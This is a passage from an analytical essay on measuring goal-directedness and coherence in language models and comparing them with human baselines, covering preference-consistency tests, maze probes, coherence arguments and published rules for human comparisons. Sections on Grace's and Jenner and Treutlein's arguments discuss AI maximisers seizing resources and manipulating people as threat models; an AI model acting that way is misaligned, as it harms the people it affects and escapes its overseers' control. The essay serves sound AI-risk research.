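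The high transitivity scores are also partly due to how the researchers calculated them. They asked about each pair twice, with the letters swapped, and averaged the two answers to cancel out the preference for a letter. That is a sensible way to measure a model's preferences between the investments themselves. But someone who asks a model for advice usually asks once, and gets an answer that includes the preference for a letter. This preference also makes the scores harder to interpret as utilities, since part of what they measure has nothing to do with investments.

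All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. By the researchers' estimates, Qwen 3 (8B) would choose an investment with a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation over one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, while Ministral 3 (8B) would choose the less risky one. Neither model is inconsistent, but a customer would get different advice depending on which one they used, perhaps without knowing it.

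Tests of consistency can use moral choices as well as financial ones. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral choices each. It checked whether the options a model usually chose in each pair fitted a single ranking, the same majority standard that Tversky applied to his gamblers. They did in 36 of the 60 sets, but in only 8 of those sets did the model also choose the higher-ranked option at least nine times out of ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. No model had one in all 12, which suggests that whether a model's choices fit a ranking depends on the severity and order of the cases.

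A model's beliefs can also be consistent in some ways but not others. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two things together as more likely than one of them alone, a mistake that people often make. But in 29% of cases, its estimates moved the wrong way when the size of a cause changed.

Buchanan and Foster had no human subjects, though economists already use their method of estimating preferences from repeated choices on people. The closest human figure comes from Bonn and St Andrews, where 62% of people at first changed a choice when other lotteries were removed. But that figure counts changed choices, while the models' score measures shifts in the odds of a choice, which may not change the usual choice. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether people's choices are steadier than the models'.

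### Looking inside the model as well

Behaviour alone can't always show whether an agent failed to pursue a goal or was mistaken about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore combined tests of behaviour with measurements of a model's internal activity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights are public, a map of a small maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time.

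The model made more wrong moves in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference, which suggests it was responding to the route rather than to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the route with a key about two thirds of the time. This resembles a slip of action in people, since the key still influenced the model's route although it no longer served any purpose. But picking up the key on an equally short route adds no steps, so only the detours count as errors.

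Arghal and colleagues trained small programs called probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and some of the model's next few moves. The model's actions broadly fitted this map. A step that looks foolish in the real maze may therefore be sensible on the model's inaccurate map, but a purely behavioural score would count it as a failure to pursue the goal.

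The probes decoded the model's representation of the goal square's location, but this does not show that the model wanted to reach it. The instructions had specified the goal, and a model may represent a location without aiming for it, just as a person can know where the town hall is without intending to go there.

People could navigate the same mazes on a screen, and researchers could compare their wrong turns with the model's. Comparing internal activity is much harder, because researchers can record all of a model's activity but only a small part of a person's brain activity.

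### Does the goal depend on the observer?

All these measures require someone to specify the goal first. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score shows how well a system fits the framework an observer has chosen, rather than a property of the system itself.

A mouse moving towards cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to stop it being hungry. When there is one piece of cheese and one hungry mouse, all of these goals predict the same movements. An observer can always describe a goal more specifically. For example, a tennis player might want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within an hour.

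Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a mouse that wants to end up in a black hole, which will swallow it whichever way it goes. Random movement then works as well as any other, so the mouse's behaviour can't show whether it has the goal. MacDermott and colleagues give a score of zero to any agent that can't affect the outcome, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse counts as affecting the outcome depends on how the observer sets up the model. They think taking ability into account, as Everitt and colleagues do, might help in such cases.

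Goal-directedness is even harder to measure when there is a second mouse. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing its rival. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. The same problem arises in tennis, where a serve to the receiver's stronger side may be a mistake or part of a good strategy of varying serves.

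Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the question either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. They conclude that the same goal can take so many internal forms that there is no common pattern to find. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim, because the program was given only the networks' fixed settings and not their activity during a task. The maze probes used activity to recover the position of the goal.

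Their main argument is right about any score that comes without a stated goal, whether the score is for a person or a machine. That doesn't make the scores arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the goal, the options and the measure of success will calculate the same number from the same behaviour, just as two economists will calculate the same CCEI from the same receipts.

Observers can also test some of their disagreements about the goal. If the man at the lemonade machine is just as happy with orange juice, he didn't specifically want lemonade. If he refuses a glass of water, he wanted more than to quench his thirst. Each test rules out some descriptions of what he wants, but others always remain untested.

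## Whether people can serve as a benchmark for goal-directed AI

Writers on AI use people as a comparison in three ways. Some treat them as proof that a capable agent need not be close to a utility maximiser. Others treat them as part of a trend in which smarter things pursue their goals less steadily. Evaluators compare a machine's test results with a person's. Each use depends on different claims about people, and the evidence supports some of those claims much better than others.

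### People as an existence proof

1. People are very capable. They have eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon.
2. People are not close to maximising any single utility function.
3. So an agent can be very capable without being close to a utility maximiser.
4. So a capable AI system need not be close to one either.

The conclusion matters because a common argument for fearing advanced AI is based on picturing it as a maximiser. Grace (2022) explains why that picture is alarming in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). Whatever a maximiser's goal is, it has a reason to control anything that would help achieve that goal. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could agree on red cubes, but if energy is short they will fight over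 it.

Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards particular goals without being utility maximisers. Exact maximisation takes more computation than any physical thing can do, so on her account anything with a goal is a pseudo-agent, and people are pseudo-agents "at best". She places pseudo-agents roughly on a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end, followed by a thermostat that also controls the windows. A system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire is much further along. She suggests that people may not be very far along, but are already enough like maximisers to be alarming.

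She then describes "weak pseudo-agents", which make some outcome much more likely while acting less like maximisers than people do. Her example is a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy that house well, but it would not look for new ways to do it, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent.

Companies have a reason to make AI more like a maximiser, because a machine with a goal saves its owner from working out the steps. But if maximisers do damage whenever their goal is slightly wrong, companies also have a reason to limit how closely AI resembles one. Grace observes that employers often prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who advances the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

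Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as close. Average consistency scores (CCEI) of 0.88 to 0.94 in the token experiments seem close to 1, but only 26% of the people at Bonn and St Andrews made 75 choices that all fitted one ranking. Most employees at one American company chose a health plan that cost them more however much care they needed. Over a whole life, the premise is surely true because people's tastes change and they forget their plans, though nobody has tested anyone for that long.

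However, human abilities can't show that weak pseudo-agents would be highly capable, because weak pseudo-agents are by definition less like maximisers than people are. The nearest human equivalent is habit, which is much like one of the robot's rules. People in Rebar's study started 65% of their behaviours out of habit, so rules of this kind evidently accomplish a lot. But people, unlike the robot, also notice when a habit has stopped serving its purpose, as the man with the breakfast tablets did.

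### Pressure to become more coherent

People might be a poor guide to AI if machines tend to become more coherent than people. Grace herself argued in 2021 that there is some pressure in this direction. She describes an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for a membership without mornings, when it could have kept the original one for $5.

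An observer could invent a utility function that fits these purchases, such as one that values talking to salesmen. But if the program's actual goal is for its owner to have both a membership and money, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a rival program without the fault may take its customers.

Grace expects an agent that reforms itself to end up much like its old self, but less wasteful. For example, an agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to acquire a strange new desire under which its old trades made sense. It should also get more done, as a company would under one chief executive rather than three who take turns in charge and reverse each other's policies. She concludes that pressure to be coherent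 is probably also pressure to be goal-directed in the everyday sense.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives four conditions that an agent must roughly meet before it will reform itself. We can compare these conditions with what people do to judge how strong the pressure to reform is. The entries for AI systems are guesses about what is technically possible.

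| Condition | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| It can detect the inconsistency | Often not: cardholders never see the bill they would have had | Developers could record every choice and search for contradictions |
| The likely loss is large enough to matter | Often small: about £65 a year for people with two cards | Small losses add up if many copies make the same choice |
| The loss motivates it to become coherent | Sometimes: people who saw a conflict with a rule they had accepted changed their choices in 47% of cases | Depends on its training |
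| It can alter its own preferences | Slowly, through practice and reflection | Developers can retrain it, and it might be able to retrain itself |

Grace argues that people still break the independence axiom on Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure to stop can't be very strong, though she adds that computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long. People are also slow to correct inconsistent choices mainly when they can't see what they are losing, since their preference reversals soon faded once traders exploited them repeatedly. If developers look for such losses and retrain their systems, AI could improve much faster than people do in ordinary life.

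One reason to doubt that they would end up as maximisers is that a repair can fail. In a later example, Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, and corrects this by valuing them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so the cycle remains. She thinks failed repairs are probably rarer than successful ones, but doesn't claim to know.

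The other reason is that developers want a system to suit them, which isn't quite the same as wanting it to be coherent. Suppose a man refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and his program buys him one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The program may be coherent, but he will still want it changed. AI Impacts therefore doubts whether coherence adds anything to the pressure from outside. If the man's own preferences are inconsistent, training the program to please him might even make it less coherent.

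### Training and evolution

AI training may also select for success more directly than evolution did. Evolution favoured people who left surviving offspring, but the people it produced want food, company and amusement, and often don't want offspring. A developer can score a system on the task itself and adjust it after every batch of attempts. If people are inconsistent partly because they were never selected for pursuing one goal, their inconsistency is weak evidence about a machine trained to pursue one.

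This is a good reason not to treat people as typical of capable agents. But it doesn't show that training produces maximisers, because developers usually train a general-purpose model on many tasks with different aims, and customers use it for other tasks.

Hägele and colleagues tested a simple case with a fixed aim by training small networks to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias shrank faster, which means they learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably. However, the networks learned only to predict the program's next step and received no reward for reaching the lowest point, so the experiment is weak evidence about systems trained by rewarding success.

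Developers can also make a machine steadier by running it several times and averaging the answers. This has no human equivalent, because nobody can ask several copies of the same person to decide independently. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. For the system that answered 11 and then 15 when the right answer was 10, averaging four answers at a time would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and the error-incoherence from 0.31 to 0.1. Averaging works less well for actions, because a system usually can't undo an action in the world and try again.

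### Can an incoherent agent do great harm?

Some critics accept that capable AI need not be close to a maximiser but deny that this makes it safe. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, whether or not it maximises anything. They agree with Grace that a system of rules could safely drive a car from one place to another. But some objectives are beyond what humanity can do now, and a system that reliably achieved one would almost by definition have to find "new and strange routes" to it. They expect most such routes to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

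They also expect people to keep giving AI systems harder objectives. A political party might use an AI system to place election advertisements without much danger. Once its opponents have one too, the party needs a system that can beat theirs, which is a harder objective.

The step from new routes to dangerous ones is the weakest part of Jenner and Treutlein's argument. A chess program finds moves no person has thought of, but it doesn't try to acquire anything outside the game. They could fairly answer that an objective such as preventing all disease isn't confined to a game. But then the danger depends on the scope of the task and the system's abilities, and we would have to judge it case by case.

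Human history supports the view that an agent can do great harm without having especially consistent preferences. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, and there is no reason to think that their preferences were unusually consistent. An agent needs to hold a goal only for as long as the harmful plan takes. Humans show that a highly capable agent can be far from a maximiser, but we cannot estimate from their example how likely such AI systems are, and it is no reason to think such systems harmless.

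### Do smarter things pursue goals less steadily?

A bolder argument uses people as part of a trend:

1. Among animals, people, organisations and AI models, the smarter ones are less coherent.
2. The same will hold for AI systems much smarter than today's.
3. So those systems will be less coherent still, and are unlikely to pursue a wrong goal steadily enough to cause a catastrophe.

The evidence for the first premise is a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher. He recruited 14 people, most of them with research experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, restate the survey's design in their paper on AI errors.

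- Four people each wrote a list: of AI models, of non-human organisms, of well-known people, and of institutions such as companies and governments. Together the lists had 60 entries.
- Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence. (One of them had also written a list.)
- Six other people ranked all 60 by coherence.

Sohl-Dickstein took the sensible precautions of not telling participants his hypothesis, shuffling the starting order for each of them, and having different people rank intelligence and coherence. Within each of the three groups (animals, organisations and AI models), the entries ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the groups did not follow a single trend. At the same level of judged intelligence, raters considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures.

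The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings for coherence differed widely. The instructions probably contributed to this by combining three different qualities: how well a thing's behaviour could be explained as trying to optimise "a single fixed utility function", how well it fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the thing was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A doctor who divides her time sensibly between her patients and her children doesn't undermine herself, but her behaviour is hard to describe with one simple function.

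Smarter things may also look less coherent because we understand them less well. Sohl-Dickstein raises this objection himself, noting that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but do more things whose purpose we can't see. The objection is strong because observers have to infer goals from behaviour, which is hard even when a person is choosing between tea and coffee. A sea anemone does so little that trying to eat and avoid being eaten explains nearly all of its behaviour. The survey could therefore have produced the same result even if coherence were unrelated to intelligence.

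Studies that measured people's consistency did not find that it fell as ability rose. Less educated people scored slightly lower in the Dutch panel, seven-year-olds were less consistent than 11-year-olds, and reasoning ability made no clear difference among the Chinese shoppers. These findings don't refute the first premise, because the tests were short and had simple options, while the survey's raters were thinking of everything an animal or a person does. But the tests did measure consistency, whereas the survey recorded opinions.

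Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested a more objective measure. A living thing's incoherence would be the share of its scarcest resource, such as time or food, that it spends on anything not directly linked to survival and reproduction. But this defines the goal in advance as survival and reproduction. A nun who has prayed for six hours a day since she was twenty would count as highly incoherent, even though she has pursued one purpose more steadily than most people do.

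Hägele and colleagues also make a theoretical case for the trend. They point out that systems that optimise one fixed quantity are a vanishingly small part of all possible systems, so we shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. But the same is true of systems that add numbers correctly, and calculators are easy to make. The chance of getting an optimiser depends on whether developers are trying to build one and how well their methods work.

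The second premise is even weaker. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that the pattern may break down if something becomes intelligent enough to examine and improve its own behaviour, and he suggests that people may do something like this when they form organisations with a mission. He also accepts that a less coherent system can be more effective. He roughly estimates a system's effective capability by multiplying its total capability by the share that serves its goal. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it to its goal has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30% has an effective capability of 30.

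The later experiments on AI models found no consistent relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence, so they don't support the argument either. The survey is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but it can't support a forecast about advanced AI.

### What a fair comparison needs

A machine that scores higher than a person on the same test of goal pursuit can be judged more goal-directed than that person only if the comparison meets several requirements. The human evidence meets some of these requirements much better than others.

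| Requirement | How the human evidence does |
|---|---|
| Person and machine do the same task, with comparable incentives | Economists can pay people for their choices, but there is no agreed equivalent for a model |
| The test has enough power to catch random choice | Good with tokens, poor with monthly supermarket purchases |
| The test separates ability from effort | Good in the pointing experiments, but consistency tests don't attempt it |
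| "People" means a defined group | The experiments describe their participants, but averages differ between groups |
| A person's score carries over to other settings | Not from tokens to groceries, where scores were unrelated |

Whether a model scores above or below people can depend on which group it is compared with. A model with a CCEI of 0.92 would score higher than the average Dutch adult, at 0.88, but lower than the average Chinese supermarket customer, at 0.94. Part of the gap between those averages may come from the tests, since the Chinese version had fewer rounds and offered only 11 answers in each. The model would therefore have to take both versions before anyone could say that it was more consistent than one group and less consistent than the other.

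The last requirement is the hardest to meet. When we say that a machine has reached human level at translation, we assume that good translators do well on most days and with most texts. People's consistency doesn't seem to carry over in this way from one kind of choice to another. A person's token score doesn't predict how consistently she buys meat and vegetables, so a model that matches her token score has matched her only on tokens. There may be no general human level of consistency for it to reach.

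### Published rules for human baselines

AI evaluators have the same problem when they compare a model's abilities with those of experts. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, found that machine-learning researchers had no agreed way of measuring human performance for such comparisons, and proposed one.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a detailed standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Its rules on human baselines would suit most other tests. A report that compares a model with people should state:

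- how many people took part, what qualified them and how the researchers recruited them
- the human scores, with a measure of uncertainty
- any difference between the people's test and the model's
- how much time people had, how much they used, and which tools they could use
- what motivated them to do well, and any sign that they didn't try.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the rules with an invented study of 15 experts, who average 62% with a 95% confidence interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. If a model scored 70% on the same test, its lead over the experts could easily be due to chance, because there are so few of them.

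They also warn that people who aren't trying will set the baseline too low. The experts in the invented study earn $200 an hour and up to $200 more for a high score, and 14 of the 15 rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. This is good practice for a test of ability, which aims to measure the best that people can do.

Pay complicates a test of goal pursuit, because how hard people try is part of what the researcher wants to measure. If she offers a large bonus, she learns how fully people pursue a goal for that bonus. If she pays nothing, many of them will be pursuing some other goal, such as getting home, so neither result is the true human score. Models aren't paid, but their results also depend on what they are told. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it". It isn't obvious which instruction to a model is equivalent to paying a person $200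 an hour.

### Ability and pursuit

A low score can also reflect a problem with the test. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reviews advice on this, including Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance (what someone does on a test) and competence (what they are able to do). The two can differ because of how researchers give the test to people and to machines. For instance, a misplaced click on the three-dimensional graph could make a Californian student look inconsistent, but a model that typed three numbers would not have that problem.

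Everitt and colleagues' formula takes ability into account. Nobody has published human scores for it, but we can add a person to the tower example, where randomly chosen blocks make a 15 cm tower. Suppose a woman who judges height better than the model could build a tower of 18.4 cm but builds one of 17.4 cm.

| | Tower built | Best it or she could do | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 17.25 cm | 18 cm | 2.25/3 = 0.75 |
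| Woman | 17.4 cm | 18.4 cm | 2.4/3.4 = 0.71 |

The person builds a taller tower than the model but uses a smaller share of her ability. The model therefore pursues the goal more fully, even though she would be the better choice for a job building towers.

Most human benchmarks in AI test whether a model can do work that people are hired to do. Some evaluators, for example, grade tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and report that a model can complete tasks that would take a person an hour. People can serve as this kind of benchmark even if their preferences are inconsistent or they would have worked less hard for half the pay. They need only know the job and make a reasonable effort, so that harder tasks generally take them longer.

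A test of a model's ability does not measure how far it pursues goals. A model that can do an hour's work may stop after ten minutes unless someone prompts it, and a weak model may use all the ability it has. Anyone who reads rising ability as rising goal-directedness is making an assumption that they need to test.

### What a human score can add

The formula's scores can be interpreted without human results, because the scale has a fixed minimum and maximum. The same is true of repaying credit cards, where the best repayment can be calculated. Human results are still useful in such tasks because they show how far a familiar kind of agent falls short of the maximum. If people typically score 0.7, for example, a model's score of 0.75 is not unusual.

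Relying on the human result alone can also hide faults that people don't have. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows that a human point of view can distort how researchers interpret a machine's results. The same can happen with tests of choice, many of which psychologists designed to catch human mistakes, such as giving too much weight to a guaranteed prize. They would not have thought to check whether someone prefers whichever investment is labelled "A", which turned out to be one of the stronger tendencies in language models.

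A usable human benchmark for goal pursuit would therefore be narrow. A researcher could recruit 200 warehouse workers, measure how accurately each judges the height of a single block, and then pay them ten cents per centimetre of tower they build. She would give a model the same blocks, try several versions of its instructions, and publish the exact wording. To test whether the scores reflect more than skill at building towers, she would repeat the comparison with a different task, such as planning a delivery route, and check whether the same workers scored near the top again.

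The researcher could then say that the model used about as much of its ability as these workers did when paid ten cents a centimetre, and another researcher could check that claim. The evidence on people does not yet support the claim that a model is as goal-directed as a person, because nobody has shown that people have a consistent level of goal-directedness across tasks and rates of pay.
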